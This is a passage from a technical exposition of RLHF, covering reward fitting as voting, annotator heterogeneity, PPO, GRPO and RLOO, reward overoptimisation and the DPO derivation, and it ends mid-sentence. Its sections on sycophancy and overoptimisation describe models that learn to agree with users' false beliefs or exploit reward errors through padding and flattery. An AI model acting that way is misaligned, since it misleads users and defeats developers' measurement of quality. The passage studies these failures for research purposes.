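The right-hand side is the Borda score of $y$. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of $\hat r(y)$ for every response, so a higher Borda score means a higher fitted reward. This result also requires a finite optimum, which Siththaranjan and colleagues ensure with a small ridge penalty. They assume pairs are drawn uniformly. The version in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* allows any distribution, provided both responses are drawn from it independently.

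Which response gets the highest fitted reward can depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, so it wins a majority against each, while B beats C 90% of the time. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, B's average win rate is 67.5% and A's is 57.5%, and the fitted reward puts B ahead by 0.29. If C makes up only 10% of the sampled responses, and A and B 45% each, A comes out ahead by 0.06. A developer who samples many poor responses like C therefore raises B's reward relative to A's, because B beats C more often than A does.

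Paraphrases of C have the same effect as more copies of it. The survey reports that Procaccia and colleagues proved that standard fitting is not robust to such near-duplicates and proposed a remedy that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others. The remedy requires a measure of how similar two texts are, and its guarantee holds only relative to that measure.

The voting rule changes again if only the majority's preference on each pair is stored, a decision that looks like data cleaning. The fit then follows the *Copeland rule*, which ranks responses by the number of pairwise contests they win. A comes first because it wins both of its contests.

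Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when annotators make no errors, a response's Borda score is its average percentile in the annotators' individual rankings. The score then ignores strength of feeling, so a response ranked last counts the same whether the annotator finds it intolerable or only slightly worse than the next one. Borda also gives annotators a reason to vote tactically. An annotator who wants A to win can vote for C over B, despite thinking B is better, to lower B's average.

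### When the reward overrules everyone

Under the conditions of the Borda result, if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response always gets the higher reward. This guarantee may not hold when the reward has shared parameters. Ge and colleagues proved that it can fail for linear rewards with fixed features, and Hollender and Kraiczy extended their result to richer classes of rewards, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

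For example, suppose a reward model's only feature is length, and responses A, B and C have 110, 100 and 400 words. A contains a necessary sentence that B lacks, and C rambles, so everyone prefers A to B and both to C. The two comparisons with C involve large differences in length and push the fitted weight on length down to −1.59 per hundred words. The model therefore scores B 0.16 higher than A, even though everyone prefers A.

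Adding a feature for the necessary sentence would fix this example. The theorem covers a broad family of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, and assumes that the learner sees every annotator's judgment on every pair, so the failure is not caused by scarce data. But the theorem proves only that the failure occurs for some set of responses and some population of annotators. It does not show how often a large network, which learns its own features, would contradict a unanimous preference among annotators.

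### How much utility can be lost

Even if a method cannot recover the mean utility exactly, one can still bound how far short it may fall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a method's *distortion* as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable mean utility to the mean utility of the policy it returns. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* sets out the bounds for utilities between 0 and 1, with each annotator following their own Bradley–Terry model with probability $\sigma(\eta\,\Delta r)$, where a larger $\eta$ means more consistent choices.

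Suppose $\eta=10$ and 19% of annotators assign a utility of 1 to A and 0 to B, while the other 81% assign 0.05 to B and 0 to A. B wins 50.4% of the labels, so a policy that maximises the fitted reward always answers B. Its mean utility is 0.04, while always answering A would give 0.19, about 4.7 times as much.

With three or more responses, the worst case for purely maximising the fitted reward grows at least linearly and at most quadratically in $\eta$. No method that receives one comparison per annotator can guarantee better than about $\eta/2$. The lower bounds apply when $\eta$ is large, and all of the bounds are for the least favourable population, so they don't predict the loss in an ordinary dataset. The bounds get worse as annotators become more consistent, because someone who always picks their favourite reveals nothing about how strongly they prefer it.

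### Whether labels can reveal the groups

Averaging would be less of a problem if the developer could tell which groups the annotators belong to. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that pairwise labels do not identify the distribution of preferences when each annotator supplies one comparison and rewards are linear in known features, even with infinitely many annotators. In their proof, half the population has reward weights $\eta$ and the other half has $-\eta$, so every pair splits 50:50 whatever $\eta$ is.

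Having each annotator choose once among three responses is enough to identify the distribution of their preferences, under mild conditions that include sufficient variety in the responses shown. Suppose half the annotators gain 2 in utility for each extra level of detail and the other half lose 2. When they compare pairs, their combined choices match those of annotators who don't care about detail. When they choose among three responses with low, medium and high detail, they pick the medium one only 12% of the time, because each half prefers an extreme. Indifferent annotators would pick it a third of the time.

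Chidambaram and colleagues' proof covers only one pairwise comparison per person, though they sometimes word their conclusion as if any finite number would fail. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that two comparisons per annotator identify the types under mild structural conditions. In the example, when annotators twice compare responses one level apart, one from the divided population prefers the same direction both times with probability 79%, compared with 50% for an indifferent annotator.

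InstructGPT's rankings contained this information, but it was lost when OpenAI split them into pairs without keeping the contractors' identities. In practice, the obstacle is more often how the data were stored than the cost of collecting new labels.

A 50:50 split can also come from people who see no difference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies whether labels can separate such hidden ties from lasting differences between people. Letting annotators record ties would help distinguish the two.

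### Labels that lean towards agreement

The discussion so far assumes that every annotator reports a genuine preference. A systematic error that many annotators share is harder to detect, because their labels may be consistent. Sycophancy is the best-studied example. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts where the user holds a false belief, and divide the responses into those that agree with that belief and those that correct it.

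They take the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Training then raises the rate of agreement on a prompt if and only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{agrees}\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\mid\text{corrects}\big],$$

where both averages are over the reference policy's responses. If the penalty is strong, this reduces to a comparison of mean rewards. If it is weak, a few very high scores can dominate. Suppose half the reference policy's responses agree, and all corrections score 0. Nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.5 and the tenth, perhaps an unusually charming one, scores 3. The mean favours correction, and at $\beta=10$ the rate of agreement slips to 49.8%. At $\beta=1$ it rises to 72%.

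To relate the reward to the labels, Shapira and colleagues take the log odds that annotators prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one and average them over such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, this average has the same sign as the gap in mean reward. That sign can differ from the one obtained by counting wins. For example, if 90% of agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time and the other 10% beat it 1% of the time, agreement wins 54% of the labels, but the average log odds are −0.09.

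When the model is misspecified, the link may not hold, and Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample. The Borda condition gives another, because fitting matches average *probabilities*, whereas the statistic averages *log odds*. Suppose one agreeing response beats one correction 99% of the time and each of two others 18% of the time, while the three corrections tie with one another. The average log odds are 0.52 in favour of agreement, but if annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted reward puts the agreeing response 0.21 below the average correction. Swapping the roles of agreement and correction gives a more worrying case, in which an audit of the labels finds no tilt towards agreement but the fitted reward has one.

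The gap is sure to have the right sign if the bias toward agreement is large enough compared with the model's errors. Shapira and colleagues prove that the gap favours agreement when the average log odds of agreement winning exceed $\varepsilon/(\delta(1-\delta))$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean error in the predicted probabilities for these pairs and all true and predicted probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of 5 percentage points and $\delta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.56, which corresponds to agreement winning about 64% of the time. With a milder bias, the gap could have either sign.

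To test whether existing reward models have such a tilt, Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses meant to endorse the mistake and 64 meant to correct it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Choosing the best of $N$ responses increased sycophancy on those prompts as $N$ grew and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

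This is good evidence for the step from reward to behaviour but weaker evidence about annotators, since a reward model can also favour agreement because it cannot identify the right answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when people label responses to their own prompts, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because the labellers may share the misconception in the prompt. Having other people label the same responses would test this. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to prevent training from increasing agreement. This correction depends on a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and they did not test the correction in training.

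### Modelling the annotators

The simplest refinement is to estimate a reliability $\kappa_j$ for each annotator $j$, which multiplies the reward differences. This requires a record of who supplied each label, enough labels per person to estimate $\kappa_j$, and a convention for the scale, since doubling every $\kappa_j$ and halving every reward leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged. In the pool where half the annotators chose at random, setting $\kappa_j = 0$ for those annotators and $\kappa_j = 1$ for the rest recovers the true rewards exactly.

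The method is unsuitable for the 30:70 population because both groups answer sensibly but want opposite things. A model with one reward and positive reliabilities therefore has to treat one group as unreliable. Liu and colleagues describe extensions in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. These allow for uneven expertise but still assume that all annotators are trying to report the same reward.

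A *mixture model* allows several rewards. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a fixed number of annotator types, which the developer must choose. They alternate between estimating the probability that each annotator belongs to each type and refitting one policy per type, weighting each annotator's labels by those probabilities. In the 30:70 population, an annotator who chooses A once has a 61% chance of belonging to the minority, and one who chooses the minority's side in three equally informative comparisons has a 95% chance. The method also assumes that an annotator's type is unrelated to the prompts they judge, which is false for the medical experts in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, who ask about their own field.

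When nobody recorded the annotators' identities, a developer can at least look for signs of disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's 2022 data, where some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness, without giving the model the objective behind each label. In one version, the responses' average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in utility on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the two combined, which showed that the method could detect the mixture.

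They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, a cautious score that penalises responses favoured by only one kind of label. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. With the cautious score, their other version did so 13.4% of the time, though its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from the cautious scoring, since the same model preferred the harmful response 32.1% of the time without it. The experiment did not train a policy on these scores.

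*Personalised rewards* go furthest in modelling differences between annotators. Liu and colleagues describe one model of the form $r(v,x,y)=v^\top\Theta\,\phi(x,y)$, where $v$ contains information about the annotator. With ten such attributes and 4,096 features, $\Theta$ has 40,960 entries. Restricting it to rank 2, so that people differ along only two directions, leaves 8,212 numbers to store. The data must cover many people and record who they are. Kirk and colleagues built PRISM, published in 2024, for this purpose, with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Liu and colleagues treat the variation between these participants as a signal to study.

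But some of that variation is noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that PRISM participants often gave near-identical exchanges very different scores, and a personalised model with few labels per person can fit this inconsistency as if it were taste. Personalisation would serve both groups in the 30:70 example if the system could identify who was asking. It does not help where one rule has to apply to everybody, such as which requests to refuse, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* adds that personalisation may reinforce what users already believe.

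### Preferences without a scalar reward

A *general preference model* takes both responses as input and predicts $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ directly. It can represent cyclic preferences because the log odds need not be additive across pairs. But it doesn't give each response a score, so there is no obvious quantity for the policy to maximise.

One option is to maximise the probability that the policy's response is preferred to one from the reference policy, minus a KL penalty (Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, summarised by Liu and colleagues). This objective is well defined for any preferences, but it amounts to a Borda count against responses from the reference policy, so the result still depends on which responses are used for comparison.

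*Nash learning from human feedback* removes that dependence by solving for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Suppose response A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the solution gives A and B one sixth of the time each and C two thirds of the time. An equal-weight Borda count would put A first because it beats B so often. That win counts for less under Nash learning because a competing policy need not give B.

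Nash learning attains the best possible distortion for large $\eta$, about $\eta/2$, and according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* the guarantee still holds with a KL penalty if the comparison is with policies equally close to the reference. The survey supports this with theorems, not experiments. A pairwise model also has more to learn from the same labels, because no common score connects its predictions for different pairs of responses. In the 30:70 example, Nash learning would not help the minority, because B wins 52% of the labels and, without a KL penalty, the learned policy always answers B.

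## Estimating the policy by reinforcement learning on the fitted reward

Most RLHF pipelines use a scalar reward despite these problems. The policy stage treats the fitted reward as correct and maximises its expected value minus $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy.

### The best policy for a given reward

If the policy could take any form, this problem would have an exact solution. For each prompt, define

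$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective for one prompt into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

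The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. DPO starts from the rearranged formula for $r$.

Suppose three responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2:

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
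| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |

Training multiplies the odds of C over A by $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at $\beta=1$ and 55 at $\beta=0.5$. A response that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

The optimal policy also retains some of the reference policy's bias. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators would choose C over A 88% of the time, but at $\beta=1$ the optimal policy gives C only 75% of the combined probability of A and C, because the reference policy gave A more probability than C. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even with a perfect reward model. Lowering $\beta$ weakens the reference policy's influence but exaggerates majorities. If annotators split 60:40 between two answers and the reference policy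 gives both equal probability, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.1$ gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*.

They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for *entropy*, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^r$ and reproduces the 60:40 split. In their experiments, a variant limited to responses that resemble natural language brought the policy's distribution 29% closer to the reward model's for Llama-2-7B and 41% closer for OPT-1.3B. Matching the split is sensible for a drink suggestion when people are divided between coffee and tea, but not for a medical question on which 40% of annotators preferred the wrong answer.

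### A stage that generates its own data

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about $10^{470}$ texts of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning therefore uses samples that the current policy generates and the reward model scores. After each update, the new policy generates the next samples. Ouyang and colleagues trained each InstructGPT policy on 256,000 responses, roughly eight for each unlabelled prompt.

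To find the direction of the update, combine the reward and the penalty for one response into

$$R(x,y)=r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The expected value of $R$ is the objective. Since $\nabla\pi_\phi=\pi_\phi\nabla\log\pi_\phi$, its gradient for one prompt is

$$\nabla_\phi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}[R(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big].$$

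$R$ itself contains $\phi$, but this adds only $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\phi]$, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. For the same reason, subtracting a *baseline* $b(x)$ that does not depend on the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. With $N$ sampled responses, the *policy-gradient estimator* is

$$\hat g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(R(x_i,y_i)-b(x_i)\big)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y_i\mid x_i).$$

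An update in this direction makes responses that beat the baseline more probable and the others less probable.

The baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. In the three-response example, starting from the reference policy, the estimated gradient for C's logit averages 0.26. A one-sample estimate has a variance of 0.46 without a baseline and 0.16 with a baseline of 0.70, the expected reward. The overall level of the rewards is arbitrary, so a reward model could equally well score the responses 10, 11 and 12. The variance would then be about 22 without a baseline, but still 0.16 with a baseline of 10.70.

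### Proximal policy optimization

PPO is still one of the most widely used algorithms for this stage, according to Liu and colleagues. It needs four networks: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a *value function*, which predicts the reward still to come after each token.

1. The policy wrote 512 responses at a temperature of 1.
2. Each token received a KL penalty, and the last token also received the reward model's score:
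$$R_t=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\mathbf{1}[t\text{ is last}]\;r_\theta(x,y).$$
The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum over its tokens, so these amounts add up to $R(x,y)$.
3. The value function, which trained alongside the policy, predicted the remaining reward at each position.
4. The *advantage* $A_t$ compared what followed a token with the prediction made before it. In the simplest version, if the value function predicts 0.5 and the remaining rewards add up to 0.9, the advantage is 0.4. InstructGPT used a refinement that can replace part of the observed total with later predictions, which reduces noise but brings in the value function's errors.
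5. The policy was updated to increase the average, over tokens, of
$$\min\big(w_tA_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(w_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that generated the responses. Training divided the 512 responses into eight groups of 64 and updated the policy once on each group, so the policy differed from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ after the first update. The ratio $w_t$ corrects for this difference. The *clip* function limits the ratio to between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon=0.2$ for InstructGPT. For a token with probability 0.30 under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, there is no further gain from raising the probability above 0.36 if the advantage is positive, or from lowering it below 0.24 if the advantage is negative.

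Clipping discourages large changes within a round, but ten rounds that each raise a token's probability by 20% multiply it by about six. Only the KL penalty depends on the total distance from the reference policy, and InstructGPT's was weak. At $\beta=0.02$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by $e^{50}$ for each point by which its reward is higher. The optimal policy need not put all its probability on a single response, because the reference probabilities of whole responses also differ by many orders of magnitude. However, 500 rounds of clipped updates probably do not reach this optimum. If they don't, the resulting policy depends on the learning rate and the stopping point as well as on $\beta$.

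PPO alone made the models worse on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, so Ouyang and colleagues also added a *pretraining term*, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi_\phi(x)]$, to the objective. Here $x$ is ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data and $\gamma=27.8$. The term greatly reduced the drop in benchmark performance and hardly changed how often annotators preferred the models' responses. With this term, $\pi^*$ is no longer the exact optimum of the objective.

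### Group baselines

A value function can be as large as the reward model and must also be trained. Two newer algorithms omit it. They sample several responses to each prompt and compute each response's baseline from the group's rewards.

*REINFORCE leave-one-out* (RLOO) compares each of $G$ responses with the average of the others:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

The baseline does not depend on response $i$, so the gradient estimate stays unbiased. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO) subtracts the whole group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and keeps PPO's clipped ratio. Both methods give every token in a response the same advantage, so they cannot give more credit to the sentence that made an answer good.

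For four responses with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 2, RLOO gives advantages of −1.33, 0, 0 and 1.33, and GRPO gives −1.22, 0, 0 and 1.22. If the rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, RLOO's advantages shrink to a tenth, while GRPO's stay the same. GRPO thus strengthens the signal from prompts whose responses have similar scores. Razin and colleagues identified such similar scores as a cause of slow learning. GRPO also amplifies differences that are only noise in the reward model.

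In *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe from Amazon, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) directly tested GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. They trained a model to search the web, with an AI judge scoring its answers. When only one answer in a group of 16 succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of 3.75 whether it scored 1.0 or only 0.1 above the rest. Without the division, the model did better at every matched evaluation, scoring between 55.8 and 64.8 on held-out questions compared with 49.7 to 58.7. This was one pair of runs on a task other than RLHF, but the result may carry over because learned rewards are noisy too.

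Chang and colleagues nevertheless name GRPO as the algorithm for their own RLHF stage. RLOO remains in use in research. It is hard to tell how common each method is among commercial developers because, as Chang and colleagues note, published accounts of post-training rarely contain the details another team would need.

### Why errors in the reward grow

Choosing responses by their fitted reward also selects for errors in it. Suppose the fitted reward is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. A response that scores 2 above average is then only 1 above average in true reward. More generally, the true share of the gain is

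$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

Under these assumptions the policy gets less true reward than the reward model predicts, but its true reward still rises with the fitted reward. The true reward can fall instead if the errors are larger for responses that the labels did not cover. Suppose the earlier example also has a rare response D, and the reference policy gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.199 and 0.001. About one in 500 pairs sampled for labelling includes D. The reward model gives D a score of 6, but its true reward is −4. The other three scores are correct.

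| Policy | Probability of D | Expected fitted reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Optimum, $\beta=2$ | 1.3% | 1.09 | 0.96 |
| Optimum, $\beta=1$ | 12.6% | 1.94 | 0.67 |
| Optimum, $\beta=0.5$ | 92.3% | 5.67 | −3.56 |

The error hardly affects the reward model's accuracy on sampled pairs, but at $\beta=0.5$ it determines almost everything the policy does. Researchers call it *overoptimisation* when the true reward falls while the fitted reward keeps rising.

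### Measuring overoptimisation

Tracking true reward with human judgements would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They held out 10% of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

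They wrote the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. The formulas that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method. The coefficient $a$ describes the early gain and $b$ the later loss. With $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, for instance, the gold score under best-of-$n$ sampling peaks at 1.25 when $d=2.5$ and returns to its starting level at $d=5$.

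The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is exactly $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so these values of $n$ correspond to divergences of about 6 and 10.

Larger proxies and more labels raised gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many labels helped, but going over the same labels four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than one with 1.2 billion parameters, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence.

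Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling to achieve the same gain, so a safe KL budget for one method cannot be applied to the other. The explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, but made training settle earlier on the same curve, much like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to their settings, and they ran most of their experiments without the penalty.

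In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold and proxy models share an architecture and the gold labels contain no disagreement, so the proxies had an easier target than human annotators provide. The points where the gold reward peaked are therefore a poor guide to where to stop optimizing a policy trained on human labels.

### How far a given number of labels can go

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how $a$ and $b$ change with the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and a share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ from a policy that ignores reward, the average gain in true reward is at most

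$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Two limits produce this bound. A policy that stays within $K$ of the starting policy cannot gain more than $s\sqrt{2K}$, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards. The labels also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of which suit the prompt, and the data contain no information about any others. The policy therefore cannot do better than choosing the best of those $2pM$ draws, and the expected maximum of normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

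If $p=1$, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 4.7 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting $K$ grow in line with $\log(pM)$, which allows only about 2.3 more units of divergence for ten times as many labels. Some of the divergence under PPO comes from changes that do not raise the reward, so the rule is a better guide to how $K$ should grow than to what its value should be.

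They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The square-root-of-log formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and did better than linear or square-root growth in every setting. Those two alternatives grow much faster, so the comparison mainly shows that returns diminish sharply. The close fit is still notable because the theory assumes independent rewards, whereas real reward models generalise between similar responses.

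### Remedies

Repeated rounds of labelling would expose D as soon as it became common. Without new labels, the remaining options are to limit how far the policy moves or to make the reward harder to exploit.

In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) tested whether an entropy bonus can replace the KL penalty. They used RLOO to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and an AI judge compared their summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate where training with the KL penalty stayed stable, every model trained with the entropy bonus quickly overoptimised. At lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model ended up no better than before reinforcement learning, and the 1-billion-parameter model improved about as much as it did without the bonus.

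The result is a practical objection to Xiao and colleagues' proposal to remove the reference policy, although they also restrict the policy to natural-sounding text. It does not contradict Gao and colleagues, since a penalty that works like early stopping can still prevent a collapse. Çağatan and Akgün ran each setting only once, so the differences between model sizes may be due to chance.

*Ensembles* apply pessimism to the reward itself. The developer trains several reward models and uses a cautious summary of their scores, such as the lowest. If three models each have a 10% chance of overrating D, the chance that all three do so is 0.1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if they share the same mistake. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which cautious scoring substantially reduced overoptimisation, particularly with noisy labels. Ensembles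 of separately pretrained models were more robust than those whose models differed only in fine-tuning, but some failures were common to every model.

*Length penalties* subtract an amount for length from the reward. If annotators preferred longer responses, or the reward model merely learned to, the policy can raise its score by padding. The penalty removes that gain but leaves other errors in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that for DPO and similar methods, a length correction changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not alleviate overoptimisation, and may have made it worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts the optimisation pressure to others. For example, a policy that can no longer gain from length might use more flattery or heavy formatting.

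### Rufus-Air

The September 2026 recipe by Chang and colleagues documents this stage in unusual detail. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for each token. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instructions and tool use. They put RLHF last to limit how long the policy trained on a learned reward, which is the easiest kind to exploit. The earlier stages had also made responses longer without making them correspondingly more useful.

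The team collected no new human judgments and took its rewards from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an open reward model. It chose prompts largely by whether that model could score the responses reliably. With prompts from HelpSteer3, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions were unsuitable because the reward model could not reliably assess whether a response had followed them. The team settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, the data that Bai and colleagues collected in 2022. Training on an unfiltered version had made coding and instruction following worse, so the team first removed every prompt whose recorded responses were missing, empty or otherwise degenerate. It did not use the original preference labels during training.

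Each round used 768 prompts, with five responses per prompt. The team released the model from round 29, after training it on about 22,000 prompts. They mention no KL penalty for this stage, although they used a small one, with a coefficient of 0.001, when training the model to search.

The length penalty lowered the score of overlong responses in proportion to their length, but only if the raw score was positive. Because the zero point for each prompt is arbitrary, a long response could go unpenalized just because scores for its prompt were generally low.

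The published training curves show the reward on training prompts, the reward on held-out prompts from the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, and the average response length. Both rewards come from the Skywork model that the policy was trained against. The held-out curve can reveal overfitting to the training prompts, but overoptimisation of the reward model could raise both curves.

Win rates judged by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4, are better evidence. They rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the monitored mathematics and instruction-following tests changed by at most 1.3 points. Malik and colleagues had found that reward models often fail to improve a policy built on a different base model, so the gain from a Qwen-based reward model on a GLM policy is an encouraging exception. On creative writing, the model still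 trailed GLM-4.5-Air, the version tuned by the base model's developer, which scored 60.3%.

These results suggest that 29 rounds did more good than harm, according to one AI judge. They do not show whether training stopped before or after the best point. To find out, the team would need people, or at least the second judge, to compare responses from several checkpoints.

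## Estimating the policy directly from preference labels

Under the KL-penalised objective, every reward has a single best policy, and from a policy one can compute the reward that would make it optimal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), used this to rewrite the likelihood of the labels as a function of the policy. DPO maximises that likelihood in a single training run, without sampling responses.

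### From reward to policy

The starting point is the closed-form optimum, rearranged as before to give the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses and cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

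Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\phi$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss for one pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\phi)=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the preferred response from −50 to −45 and lowers that of the rejected response from −48 to −53. The difference inside $\sigma$ is then $0.1\times(5+5)=1$, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31.

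The quantity $\hat r_\phi=\beta\log(\pi_\phi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's *implicit reward*. In the earlier example with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and $\beta=1$, the optimal policy has implicit rewards of −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Each is 1.03 below the true reward, but this constant offset does not matter because the labels do not determine the overall level of the rewards.

Writing $\Delta$ for the difference in implicit reward, the gradient is

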